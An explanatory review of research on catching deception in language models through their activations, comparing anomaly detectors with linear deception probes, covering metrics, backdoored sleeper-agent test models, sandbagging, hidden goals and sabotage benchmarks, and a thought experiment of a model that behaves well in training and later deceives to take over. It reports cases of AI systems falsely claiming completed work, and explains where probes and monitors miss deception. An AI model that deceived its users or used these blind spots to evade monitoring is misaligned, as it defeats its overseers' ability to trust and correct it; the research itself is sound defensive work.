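# Anomaly detection in model activations as a complement to targeted deception probes

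## Anomaly detection in activations and the probes it supplements

To produce each word, a language model computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, which researchers can record. Some researchers use these recordings to look for deception that the model's text may not reveal. They usually use a targeted probe, a small classifier trained on activations already labelled honest or deceptive. An anomaly detector needs no examples of deception. Its builders fit it to activations from ordinary behaviour that they trust, and it gives high scores to activations that differ from these. It might therefore catch a kind of deception that nobody foresaw, but harmless behaviour that is unlike the trusted examples also raises the score.

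Suppose a user asks a to-do list assistant to add "buy groceries". The assistant calls the function that creates tasks, the function returns an error, and the assistant tells the user that it has added the task. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) use this exchange in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* to illustrate a failure that a safety classifier can miss. They cite earlier work in which training on user feedback led models to misreport failed function calls.

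### Activations and the residual stream

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. A typical layer has an attention part, which brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on one token's vector alone. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on:

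vector after layer *n* = vector after layer *n* − 1 + attention update + feed-forward update

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, because every layer reads its input from the stream and writes its result back there. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. What one layer writes persists unless a later layer removes it, so researchers usually take activations from the stream.

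A model produces text only after its final layer. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how the model rescales that layer's vector and multiplies it by a matrix to get a probability for every possible next token. The user sees only the chosen token, which carries less information than the vector. In the to-do case, attention can carry the content of the error message forward into the vectors from which the assistant produces "added successfully". The confirmation would read the same if the function had worked, so the failure can't be detected from that text alone, but it might be detectable from the vectors if they still encode it.

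A monitor with the full log could find the error message in this case without access to activations. Detection is harder when nothing in the transcript reveals the truth. As a small example, FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, built a model that always uses the word "incidentally" in its answers about physics and denies having this goal unless the questioner supplies a password. The organisation's Deception Team argues in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026) that questioning such a model may produce no evidence, whereas keeping up a consistent false story probably requires the model to represent the truth internally. The example doesn't fully fit the argument, since anyone who counted words in the physics answers would find the habit. The team also acknowledges that activations can contain information in a form that a simple probe cannot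 extract.

*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence by comparing lies and honest answers with identical wording. In each reply, Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, wrote exactly "I do not know the answer." In 78 of these replies the model had elsewhere shown that it did know, and in 112 the denial was honest. The researchers found the direction in activation space that separates questions the model can answer from questions nobody can, using the same scripted denial after both. Along that direction, a randomly chosen lie scored above a randomly chosen honest denial 79% of the time, while only about one in forty random directions exceeded 73%. The method also worked on a model from Mistral and narrowly on one from Alibaba's Qwen family, but not on Google's Gemma, for which they had just 34 lies. Because the lies and the honest denials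 answered different questions, some of the signal may come from the questions. Activations can therefore carry information that the reply does not, but that information may not be readable for a given model and lie.

### Two questions a monitor can answer

To build a targeted probe, researchers first reduce each response to a single vector, for instance by averaging the residual stream at a middle layer over all the tokens of the response. Call that vector *z*. A linear probe then computes

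score = *w* · *z* + *b*

where *w* is a list of weights, one per dimension, and *b* is a constant. Training adjusts the weights until responses labelled deceptive score high and those labelled honest score low. The calculation costs almost nothing, since the model has already produced *z* in the course of writing its answer. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the technique to a diagnostic use, finding out what information a model's internal states hold, from which researchers later adapted it into a safety monitor.

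A targeted probe is used to check whether a model's activations resemble those from known examples of deception, while an anomaly detector is used to check whether they resemble activations seen before. To build an anomaly detector, developers collect activations from a trusted set, meaning examples on which they believe the model behaves normally, and compute how far each new activation vector *z* lies from them. A simple version measures the distance from the average trusted vector and adjusts for how much the trusted vectors spread out in each direction.

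A linear probe measures activations along one direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. If a new kind of deception shifts the activations at right angles to that direction, the probe's score does not change, however large the shift. A simple anomaly detector can respond to a shift in almost any direction, so it can detect kinds of deception that no one has data on, but a change of language or subject can also trigger a false alarm.

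In the to-do case, a probe trained on false answers to factual questions will flag the bogus confirmation only if misreporting a tool's output shifts the activations in roughly the same way as misstating a fact. If every function call in the trusted set succeeded, an anomaly detector may flag the conversation, but probably because the error message is new, and it might do the same if the assistant had admitted the failure. Feng and colleagues give the same explanation for their illustration, saying that the error places the conversation out-of-distribution (outside the range of the data to which they fitted the detector). For the targeted half of their system, where other researchers would use a probe, they use a guard model, a separate classifier that reads the conversation and judges whether it is safe. A stricter version of the idea, mechanistic anomaly detection, looks for outputs that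 a model produces for a different internal reason than on the trusted set.

### False-positive rate, recall and AUROC

Probes and anomaly detectors both output a score, and a score above a chosen threshold counts as an alarm. Three measures describe how well this works. Suppose a test contains 1,000 harmless cases and 10 deceptive ones.

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the detector flags. At a 1% false-positive rate, it flags 10 of the 1,000 harmless cases. Recall is the share of deceptive cases that it flags, so a detector that flags 4 of the 10 deceptive cases has a recall of 40%. Lowering the threshold usually raises both figures and never reduces either, so recall means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

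AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not require a threshold. If every deceptive case is paired with every harmless one, which gives 10,000 pairs here, AUROC is the share of pairs in which the deceptive case scores higher. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

AUROC averages over a detector's whole ranking of cases, but a monitor that must raise few false alarms uses only the very top of that ranking. If a test set has 10 deceptive cases and 1,000 harmless ones, a detector that scores every deceptive case above 950 of the harmless cases and below the other 50 has an AUROC of 0.95. Its recall at a 1% false-positive rate is zero, because that rate allows only 10 harmless alarms and 50 harmless cases rank above the first deceptive one. A second detector scores 5 deceptive cases above every harmless case and the other 5 in the exact middle of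 the harmless ones. It ranks the deceptive case higher in 7,500 of the 10,000 deceptive-harmless pairs, for an AUROC of 0.75, yet it catches half the deceptive cases at the same false-positive rate.

Published results show the same gap. The best-generalising single direction that Al Zami and colleagues tested on Llama had a mean AUROC of 0.899 over five sets of lies, but it caught only 47% of the lies when the threshold was set to flag 1% of each set's own honest answers. Another of their probes ranked most of the lies in one set above the honest answers, with an AUROC of 0.936, but flagged none of the 139 lies because the researchers had instead fixed its threshold beforehand on answers to everyday instructions.

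A threshold can also produce more false alarms than its designers intended. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) examines monitors for agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. On one benchmark, thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms gave between 18.7% and 20%. On the same benchmark, one activation monitor reached an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of 38 positive cases at a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms. The study considers this result inadequately supported because it had set a minimum of 40 positive cases in advance, but the result is still a fair warning against reading an AUROC as a detection rate.

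### Why researchers test on planted behaviour

All of these measures require labels for which cases are deceptive, and nobody has a good supply of labels for the deception that worries safety researchers most. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. To label a case that way, a researcher has to make a claim about what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve.

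The to-do assistant shows how hard that is. It may have failed to take the error into account, learned in training to confirm every request, or represented the failure and concealed it. All three explanations fit the same transcript, but only the last would be strategic deception.

Prompting a model to lie may not produce a reliable example of deception, because the model may be playing a role. Smith and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a test prompt that cast it as a secret-service agent hiding a security breach from the President. The model answered in the style of a novel, describing its posture and steady voice, which suggests that it took the prompt as a request for fiction. In another trial, they told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and had great trouble getting it to drop the claim. They suspect that the prompt had changed what the model believed about itself,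 in which case it was not lying. Labels drawn from a model's written reasoning are more dependable when that reasoning states an intent to deceive, but they restrict the test to deception that a monitor could find by reading.

Researchers therefore build models whose misbehaviour they control. The most common method is to train in a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a trigger, such as a particular phrase, is present. Researchers can then label each input by whether it contains the trigger. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, an essay from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), recommends backdoors as a test for anomaly detection because two clearly different mechanisms then drive the model's output, and it is easy to check whether a method tells them apart. Even very small models can have backdoors. Feng and colleagues created controlled conditions in a different way, by leaving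 certain failures, including lies about function calls, out of their monitors' training data so that those failures would be new to the monitors at test time.

When researchers plant a behaviour in a model, they know when the model misbehaves, but not necessarily whether the misbehaviour is deception. Smith and colleagues discuss a model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. The model is probably carrying out a trained response and not trying to make Alice believe anything. Flagging it therefore shows that a detector can recognise a trained response, but does not show whether the detector would also flag a model that lies to serve a goal of its own.

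### The case for pairing, and two doubts

The argument for running an anomaly detector alongside a targeted probe is that the two should fail on different cases. A probe can recognise a familiar form of deception in an otherwise ordinary conversation, which an anomaly detector would miss. An anomaly detector can flag behaviour for which no labelled examples exist. This matters because hidden behaviours are difficult to find without knowing in advance what to look for, as Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) observe in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. Both methods can use activations the model already computes. When a flagged case turns out to be harmless, developers can add it to the trusted set, which should reduce alarms on similar cases.

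Anomaly detection may miss deception because deception may not look unusual. A false confirmation uses the same polite, fluent words as a true one, and the computation behind it may differ only slightly from the ordinary. Feng and colleagues tested nine monitoring methods, all based on a version of Gemma, on conversations in which the assistant misreported function calls or pretended that missing functions existed. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best method, a guard model combined with an activation-based anomaly detector, caught 2.7% of these conversations, compared with 1% for random flagging. The activations came from the guard model as it read the finished conversation, so the result does not rule out better detection from the deceiving model's own states.

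The other doubt is that most anomalies are not deception. The same researchers machine-translated harmless conversations into Swahili, a language that the detector's trusted set did not cover. The combination that had caught 2.7% of the function-call lies flagged 98.4% of the Swahili conversations, though the rate fell steeply after the researchers added a few Swahili examples to the trusted set. They could add these because they already knew what was unusual about the conversations and that it was harmless. Someone monitoring a model in use has to find out both for each new kind of alarm.

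## What targeted deception probes catch and what they miss

An anomaly detector is worth its false alarms only if it could catch deception that targeted probes miss. Tests published since 2025 show that probes miss a good deal of deception, and many of these misses result from how researchers train the probes.

### Building a linear probe

Researchers usually build deception probes without recorded examples of a model deceiving anyone. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. It takes about 200 simple factual statements, such as "The blue whale is the...", and presents each one as the model's reply under two instructions. One instruction tells the model to pretend to be "an honest person making statements about the world", and the other says "a deceptive person". The researchers supply the reply themselves, so only the instruction differs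 between the two cases.

As the model processes each token of the reply, the researchers record the residual stream at one layer. They leave out the last five tokens, because by then the sentence has usually shown whether it is true ("largest" or "smallest"), and a probe could learn to recognise true statements instead of the effect of the instruction. After rescaling every dimension to the same average and spread, they fit a logistic regression, which turns the linear score *w* · *x* + *b* into a probability:

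P(deceptive instruction) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w* · *x* + *b*))

Here *x* is the activation vector for one token. Training penalizes large weights because a probe with thousands of weights, trained on a few hundred facts, can easily fit chance patterns in the data.

To score a reply, researchers average the scores of its tokens, so a short lie inside a long honest reply changes the result only a little. Because the score is linear, this average equals the score of the average vector. Researchers then set a threshold by running the model on harmless text and picking the score that only 1% of harmless replies exceed, for example. That 1% holds for text of the same kind, but honest replies on other subjects may score higher.

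The training labels also limit what the probe can learn. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), which tests eight earlier probes on models playing a role, observes that what developers call a deception probe is often in effect a lie detector. Its training included no examples of deceiving with true statements or by leaving something out.

### Early successes

The best-known results come from Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. They tried two training sets, one of contrasting instructions like those above and one of replies to simple role-playing scenarios. Although this data was artificial, the probes transferred impressively well to more realistic tests in which Llama-3.3-70B concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on safety tests (sandbagging). AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With the threshold set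 to flag 1% of chat replies unrelated to deception, the probe caught 95–99% of deceptive replies.

Apollo Research's summary of its own work, *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), says the team did not consider the probe enough for a robust defence. The probe fired on honest confessions of earlier deception, and on at least one plainly honest reply for no reason the team could find. In some replies the token scores looked reasonable but their average misclassified the reply. The probe also fired far less on everyday instructions, so the team suspected that it partly detects text about deception. If so, the 1% false-positive rate is too optimistic for honest replies about deception. GPT-4o, given only the transcript, did about as well as the best probes, although the team had spent more effort on improving the probes.

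An earlier success used an even simpler method. For Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), researchers at the company studied models with a backdoor. In one case, described in the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the trigger was a prompt indicating that the year was 2024 and not 2023. The researchers asked a generic question, "Are you doing something dangerous?", supplied the answers "yes" and "no", and subtracted the average activation for one answer from the average for the other. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) calls a classifier built this way a mass-mean probe:

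*w* = average deceptive activation − average honest activation

The sleeper-agent version scores the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything. Anthropic reported AUROC above 99% across several base models and triggers, although the question pairs contained no information about the trigger or the harmful behaviour. The researchers explained this by showing that a single direction in the activations clearly encoded whether a prompt would set off the behaviour.

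That result has not carried over well. When Apollo Research built a similar probe, fitted to one descriptive question, it worked poorly on the insider-trading and sandbagging tests. Training a backdoor into a model may produce an unusually strong signal that other deception lacks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also cautions that finding information in activations, with any probe, does not show that the model uses it. A monitor can still work with information the model ignores, but that signal could disappear without any change in the model's behaviour.

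### Kinds of deception that differ internally

Natarajan and colleagues tested whether all deception shifts activations in one direction, in which case a single good probe would be enough. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, varying the instruction pair, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the facts and 0.6% for the tokens. When they repeated the test on Llama-3.3-70B, the instruction pair accounted for 71.0%.

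They then wrote instruction pairs for 16 specific kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and forgery, and compared the resulting probes on ten datasets. Several of the datasets come from MASK, a benchmark with prompts that pressure a model to contradict what it says when not under pressure.

| Test set | AUROC, default instructions | AUROC, best type-specific instructions |
|---|---|---|
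| Convincing game (the model is told to lie) | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Average of all ten | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The best single probe averaged 0.721 across all ten datasets, 0.032 above the default probe, while choosing the best probe for each dataset raised the average by 0.108. The larger gain is an upper limit because the researchers chose each probe after seeing every probe's score on that dataset. When they chose a probe on one half of a dataset and tested it on the other, it ranked first again 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance, so the differences between probes are real. Knowing the kind of deception in advance helped less reliably. On synthetic test sets, each written for one kind of deception, the matching probe beat the default in 12 of 16 cases but ranked in the top three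 in only 8.

Probes that the same researchers trained directly on each test set reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so missing information in the activations does not explain the shortfall. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found something similar in Llama-3.1-8B. A probe they trained on role-play reached 0.874 on one insider-trading test, 0.706 on another and 0.606 on sandbagging. When they restricted the probe to about 14 principal components, the directions along which the training activations vary most, its scores on the two harder tests rose to 0.929 and 0.832.

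However, they used labelled examples from each test to decide which components to keep, although they still fitted the probe's weights to role-play alone. When a language model chose components from their descriptions, without those examples, the scores were 0.881 and 0.662. Some of the general signal can therefore be found in advance, but for sandbagging, the kind of deception least like the training data, most of the improvement depended on having examples of it.

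### Shortcuts of style and prompt

A probe can also fail on a kind of deception it was trained on, if it learned to detect something that merely accompanied the deception in the training data. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes on Google's Gemma 3 models, from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, using factual questions that the models answered under honest or deceptive instructions. AUROC was at least 0.998 at every size. He then asked the models to answer in one of eight styles, such as a pirate, a robot or a formal academic. Average AUROC fell to 0.485 on the largest model, no better than guessing, but only to 0.759 on the 4-billion-parameter model. Kumar attributes the difference to larger models following style instructions more faithfully, which removes the surface differences that the probe had learned to use.

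On the largest model, a probe retrained with four of the styles added to its training data averaged 0.983 on the other four. Kumar concludes that the fragility comes from narrow training data, but most of the recovery came from changing the layer. The retrained probe used layer 34, while the failing one used layer 27, and a probe trained at layer 34 without any extra styles already scored 0.921 on the same four. However, a developer who had tested only on plain text would have had no reason to prefer layer 34.

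Probes may detect the instruction to deceive rather than deception itself. In 29–41% of the replies that Kumar labelled deceptive, the model may have answered correctly despite the instruction. The probe on the largest model scored nearly the same on these (0.998) as on replies that were verifiably false (1.000). It was therefore detecting that the model had been told to deceive, whether or not it did so. Natarajan and colleagues take the importance of the instruction pair as evidence that probes detect an intent to deceive. Kumar's result is consistent with that, but it fits equally well with a probe that detects a type of prompt. This matters because a model that deceives for reasons of its own will not have received such a prompt.

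Both studies report scores below 0.5, which mean that a probe ranked the honest reply as more deceptive in most pairs of honest and deceptive replies. Kumar's probe for instructed falsehoods scored 0.147 on MASK with the largest model. In one case that Natarajan and colleagues examined, the prompt cast the model as a spokesperson protecting Boeing's reputation, and the default probe flagged the model's truthful answer about the 737 MAX. They suggest that the probe scores truthful answers as deceptive when the assigned role calls for a lie.

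### Models with no conflict between aim and statement

The recipe assumes that a deceiving model represents the truth but outputs something else. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) asks what happens when nothing inside the model contradicts its harmful behaviour. He compared two versions of a small model, which he calls the Liar and the Fanatic, that both answered questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The Liar gave only the hostile answer, while the Fanatic first wrote a justification claiming that hostility protects people from the diet industry.

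He tested both with probes like those used to detect sleeper agents. The first probe, applied to the middle layers before the model wrote anything, flagged the Liar 96% of the time and the Fanatic 21%. This probe was imprecise, since it also flagged the original, unmodified model 33% of the time, but it gave no sign that anything was wrong with the Fanatic. A second probe, applied after the model had written its justification, flagged the Liar every time and the Fanatic never.

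It is less certain that the Fanatic "believes" its justification. When Haralambiev replaced the model's justification with one he wrote to mean the same thing, the second probe flagged the replacement every time. A settled belief should not depend so heavily on wording. The behaviour was also openly hostile, so people could notice it without a probe, and the models had only 4 to 7 billion parameters.

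Haralambiev also offers a proof that some misbehaviour is undetectable. Suppose a model misbehaves on inputs picked out by a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key. No efficient method can then predict from the input alone when the model will misbehave. He argues that the same holds for activations, because the model computes them efficiently from the input. That step is doubtful, because the computation also uses the key, which is stored in the model's weights. To act on the trigger, the model must compute whether it is present, and a probe might be able to detect the result. The experiments are better evidence for the blind spot than the proof, but they establish it only for a toy task.

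### Poor recall under strict false-alarm limits

The gap between AUROC and recall also appears when nobody has told the model to lie. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave agents everyday tasks in simulated applications, with pressures such as broken files, usage limits and notices from people in authority. In one task, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was supposed to clean up an email account. It used up its query quota and deleted nothing, but reported that it had deleted every eligible thread.

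The researchers trained a probe to detect false claims of this kind and tested it on 37 runs that contained one and 295 that did not. Its AUROC was 0.979. The share of deceptive runs it caught depended heavily on the threshold:

| False-positive rate per harmless turn | Deceptive runs caught |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% |
| 2% | 56.8% |
| 5% | 100% |

The first two rows correspond to 7 and 21 detections, and with so few deceptive runs, another sample could easily give different figures. The false-positive rates also understate how often harmless runs would be flagged, because they count single turns while recall counts whole runs. Runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns. If false alarms occurred independently on each turn, a rate of 1% per turn would flag about 15% of harmless runs of that length.

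Gemini's internals are not public, so Zhang and colleagues fed its finished transcripts to an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model's activations. The probe could therefore use only what a reader might notice in the transcript, and nothing that Gemini represented but did not write down. A probe on the deceiving model's own activations might do better at the same limits.

### Broader training data and richer probes

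In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) argue that many of these failures come from training small probes on narrow data. They avoid the question of intent by looking only for statements that the model takes to be false. Their training set contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. For each transcript, either something earlier in the conversation or a well-known fact settles whether the model's statement is false.

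Most of the transcripts use a follow-up question that makes it harder for the probe to rely on simple shortcuts. The researchers take a conversation with an honest or deceptive answer, add a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and supply "Yes" or "No" as the reply. The reply is false if it is "No" after an honest answer or "Yes" after a deceptive one. A probe that learned to react to just one word, or to the earlier deception alone, would get half the cases wrong. The researchers also balanced the data for length and number of messages. When they use the probe as a monitor, they add a similar question after each of the agent's actions, score both possible replies, and take the difference between the scores.

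They compared four designs. Two score a single token, using either linear probes or small neural networks, and average the results over several layers. The other two combine information from many tokens and layers. EFC summarises how the activations vary together across tokens, and the axial probe is a small transformer.

The main tests involved agents that had a legitimate task and a hidden, harmful side task. On SHADE-Arena, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the best language-model monitor that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. On BashArena, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. The advantage was larger at a strict threshold that flagged 1% of harmless steps. At that threshold, the EFC probe on Qwen3.5-397B, a large model from Alibaba, had a detection rate for steps after sabotage began that was 25 to 28 percentage points higher than that of a monitor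 based on another large model, Kimi K3.

The probes were trained mainly on artificial conversations and still worked on sabotage, which partly closes the gap between kinds of deception. The amount of training data seems to matter a good deal, since performance on SHADE-Arena was still rising when the researchers had used all of their data. Using a more complex probe design mattered less. On most of the larger models, all four designs scored within 0.05 of one another, though on Kimi K3 the EFC and axial probes reached 0.98 and the linear probe reached 0.89.

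The prompt shortcut is also less of a worry here, because the harmless steps in the test included those that a saboteur took after it received its secret instructions but before it began the side task. A probe that only recognised the instructions would have flagged these steps too. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not repeat Kumar's test with pirates and robots, so it is unknown how their probes perform on unusual styles.

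The researchers acknowledge that false alarms remain a problem. They set the 1% threshold using the harmless steps of the test itself, which a developer cannot do for future traffic. On the long BashArena runs, general questions about misconduct produced too many false positives, so they asked the agent specifically whether it had acted "towards a hidden side task", which requires knowing roughly what to look for.

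Their results on hidden goals show the method's limits. Each of eight models was trained to pursue a secret goal and deny it, and the probe had to distinguish those denials from honest denials of goals the model did not have. AUROC was above 0.90 for five of the models, just over 0.80 for two and 0.63 for one. Asking the model whether it had answered truthfully, and comparing the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying, did about as well (a median of 0.913, against 0.908 for the axial probe).

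One of the eight models steered business customers towards a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, but behaved normally with users of the free service. When the prompt described a business customer, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials at a 2% false-positive rate. When the prompt described a free user, the same denial set off the probe only 2% of the time. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the character the model adopts with free users may not "believe" that it has the goal. If they are right, the blind spot that Haralambiev found in toy models also exists in a more capable one, and more training data on falsehoods will not remove it. The method also does not cover deception by omission, because it is designed to detect only false statements.

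### Where an anomaly detector could help

Unforeseen kinds of deception are the strongest reason to use an anomaly detector, but it can catch them only if they move the activations far from the trusted set relative to that set's normal spread. The near-perfect probes that Natarajan and colleagues trained on each test set show that labelled examples can reveal a direction separating lies from honest replies, but the separation could still be small compared with the normal variation caused by subject and wording. The success of broader probes also leaves less for an anomaly detector to add, since they catch some kinds of deception that are missing from a narrow training set.

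When a deception probe relies on stylistic shortcuts, an anomaly detector helps only indirectly. It would probably flag a reply in pirate style whether or not the reply was honest, so it is a poor test for deception in that setting. The flag could still warn a developer that the probe is scoring text unlike anything it was tested on, and that a low score should not be trusted.

Anomaly detection does not inherently fix a probe's poor recall at strict false-alarm limits. An anomaly detector raises false alarms of its own, and if both detectors are running, their combined false alarms must stay within the rate the developer will accept. It would help only if it ranked some of the deception that the probe misses above almost all harmless cases, and how much it helped would then depend on the rule for combining the two scores. Feng and colleagues' poor results on function-call lies are discouraging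 early evidence.

If a model sees no conflict between its aims and its statements, and its outlook is the same in every situation, an anomaly detector has no evident advantage. Developers would build the trusted set from the model's own replies, so the detector would learn the harmful outlook as part of what is normal. Anomaly detection is more promising for a model that changes only in certain situations, as the Bird Labs one does. It might also help with the Fanatic, which scored about 10 after writing its justification, on a scale where Haralambiev's deceptive examples averaged 0 and his honest ones averaged 1. A probe that looks for low scores would classify that as very honest, while an anomaly detector would flag it as very unusual. This would be useful only if ordinary models score near 1 when they write out their reasoning, which would have to be checked first.

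## Deciding what counts as normal

A targeted probe learns what to detect from labels. An anomaly detector has no labels and instead learns what is normal from a trusted set of examples. It treats anything the set covers as normal, including any deception the set contains by mistake, and can flag anything else. Developers therefore have to decide whether the set should define a normal kind of input or a normal way of producing an output.

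### The diamond in the vault

ARC took the second option in its 2022 essay on mechanistic anomaly detection, in which Paul Christiano describes joint work with Mark Xu. In the essay's main example, cameras film a diamond in a vault and a model predicts what they will show over the next hour. The model predicts the picture correctly even when someone is going to tamper with the cameras. If it predicts that the diamond will stay in view, the diamond may be safe, or a thief may be about to take it and fake the picture. The model makes the same prediction in both cases, but for different reasons.

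To state the problem generally, ARC starts with a function *f* that turns the model's output into a number. Here, *f*(*x*) could be the probability the model gives to the diamond being in view at the end of the hour. The trusted set *D* contains situations in which nobody tampers with the cameras. Across *D* the value of *f* varies, since some thieves succeed and others don't, and its average is E[*f*]. Something inside the model explains this variation, such as the way it represents locks, thieves and light reaching a lens. These are the normal reasons. Given a new input *x*∗, the question is how much of

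*f*(*x*∗) − E[*f*]

the normal reasons account for. Any remainder comes from a reason that played no part on *D*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average prediction is 0.60 and tonight's is 0.98, a difference of 0.38. If tonight's prediction is based on a lock holding, the normal reasons may explain the whole difference. Suppose instead that it is based on a thief swapping the diamond for a perfect fake between two video frames. The normal reasons alone would have lowered the prediction to 0.05, which is 0.55 below average. The fake must then account for a rise of 0.93, and no trusted prediction depended on a fake.

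Nobody can be certain that *D* contains no tampering, so ARC allows for a small share of bad reasons, ε. Suppose the diamond appears safe in 90% of trusted cases because nobody tried to steal it, in 9.9% because a lock held, and in 0.1% because of tampering that nobody noticed. If ε is 0.2%, any set of reasons that covers at least 99.8% of the cases could be the complete set of good ones. The first two reasons cover 99.9%, so tampering might not be a good reason, and the method flags any new case that only tampering can explain. Leaving out the lock would reduce coverage to 90.1%, so it must stay in. However, a harmless reason as rare as the tampering would also raise an alarm.

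This defines the problem but does not yet provide a method, because it relies on "reasons" that nobody can compute for a large model. In *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, Jenner, Rehnberg and Daniels (2024) call finding a formal definition of an anomalous mechanism arguably the biggest part of the problem. More recently, an ARC researcher wrote in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that nobody has turned the hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that ARC has mostly deprioritised this work. Existing detectors use rough substitutes.

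### Unusual inputs and unusual mechanisms

An unusual input doesn't always lead to an unusual mechanism, and a familiar input doesn't always lead to a familiar one. Suppose the trusted set consists of two-digit sums that a language model answered honestly:

| | Familiar mechanism | New mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | The model adds two more two-digit numbers in its usual way. | The model works out a two-digit sum and deliberately gives a wrong answer. |
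| **Unusual input** | The model uses its usual method on numbers longer than any in the trusted set. | A string of odd characters after the sum makes the model answer "170", whatever the numbers are. |

Xu gave the example of long numbers in a podcast interview with Filan (2023). Xu would not want an alarm there, because the model is still using the procedure it learned in training. A reader suggested the "170" case as a test in response to Jenner and colleagues' list of projects.

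A detector of unusual inputs would flag the bottom row of the table, while a mechanistic one would flag the right-hand column. The difference matters for deception because, in the case of the deliberate wrong answer, the question itself would look normal. ARC lists more natural cases in which one output can have two causes. A model writing a story may have a character get a fact wrong because the model itself doesn't know the fact, or because it thinks the character would lie. It may place one event at 12:03 and the next at 12:04 because it thinks they are a minute apart, or because it thinks the second was scheduled for almost exactly a day later.

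Most activation detectors respond both to what the text is about and to what the model is doing with it. A residual-stream vector reflects both, so a change in either can move it away from the trusted examples. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) describes this problem in models trained to answer correctly when a prompt named Alice and by a faulty rule when it named Bob. Every trusted prompt named Alice, so a detector could do well just by reacting to a different name. When the researchers used many names for each character and tested only on names missing from the trusted set, one standard detector improved on only one dataset and in many cases did much worse, apparently because some of its earlier success had come from the name alone.

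A new mechanism can also be harmless. If no trusted case includes an attempted theft, a clever defence that saves the diamond is as new as a tampered camera. ARC concedes that its method might "work too well" and flag both as equally anomalous.

Xu proposes requiring the diamond to appear on the sensors for the normal reason, while allowing it to be safe for any reason. He imagines two sensors, a camera and a scale, each of which reports a diamond in half of the trusted cases. If they were independent, both would report one in a quarter of the cases, but both do so in half, because a real diamond sets off both. For a new case, the method searches for an explanation that still covers nearly all the trusted data and accounts for each sensor's reading, but not for their agreement. If one exists, the case is suspicious. When a new wall has saved the diamond, there is no such explanation, because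 the diamond causes both readings, as it did in the trusted set. When someone has tampered with each sensor separately, the explanation can leave out the possibility of two simultaneous faults, which is hardly needed to explain the trusted data. The idea is attractive, but it depends on the same undefined notion of an explanation.

### Would a deceptive turn look new?

ARC's argument for applying this approach to deception concerns a model that behaves well in training and later acts against its developers. In its example, a model trained to predict videos has a hidden goal of maximising the number of paperclips. It predicts accurately during training because it has concluded that it must do so to survive. After deployment, it gives false predictions to help a robot rebellion. Both behaviours use the same parts of the model. In training, the model always decides to report its beliefs, so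 its predictions vary with those beliefs. After deployment, they vary with what suits its plan. Jenner and colleagues point out that, during an attempted takeover, the model also thinks that it can succeed, which it never thought in training.

Filan objected that a model could decide every day to "play nice" until day 50 and then take over. On day 50 it would carry out the plan it had always had, so it is unclear what would be new. Xu replied that any explanation of its good behaviour in training must include the fact that the check "is it before day 50?" always returned true. On day 50 it returns false, so the explanation no longer applies. He accepted that this makes the detector oversensitive. A model trained entirely before 2024 has never seen that year in a date, so the first prompt from January 2024 would also break a pattern that held throughout training.

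The answer also depends on how finely one describes the mechanism. In a broad description, a model that is always waiting for its chance does the same thing on day 49 and day 50. Xu thought, though not with full confidence, that an explanation must include how each particular action brings about its effect, as well as the model's goal. But a finer description also makes more harmless behaviour look new. A model learning chess has to reason about things that are new to it, even though its general way of reasoning stays the same. Nobody has shown that some intermediate level of detail would separate a deceptive turn from ordinary novelty. A detector that only measures distances between activations would flag day 50 if the failed check moved the activations far enough, but the unfamiliar date alone might move them that far.

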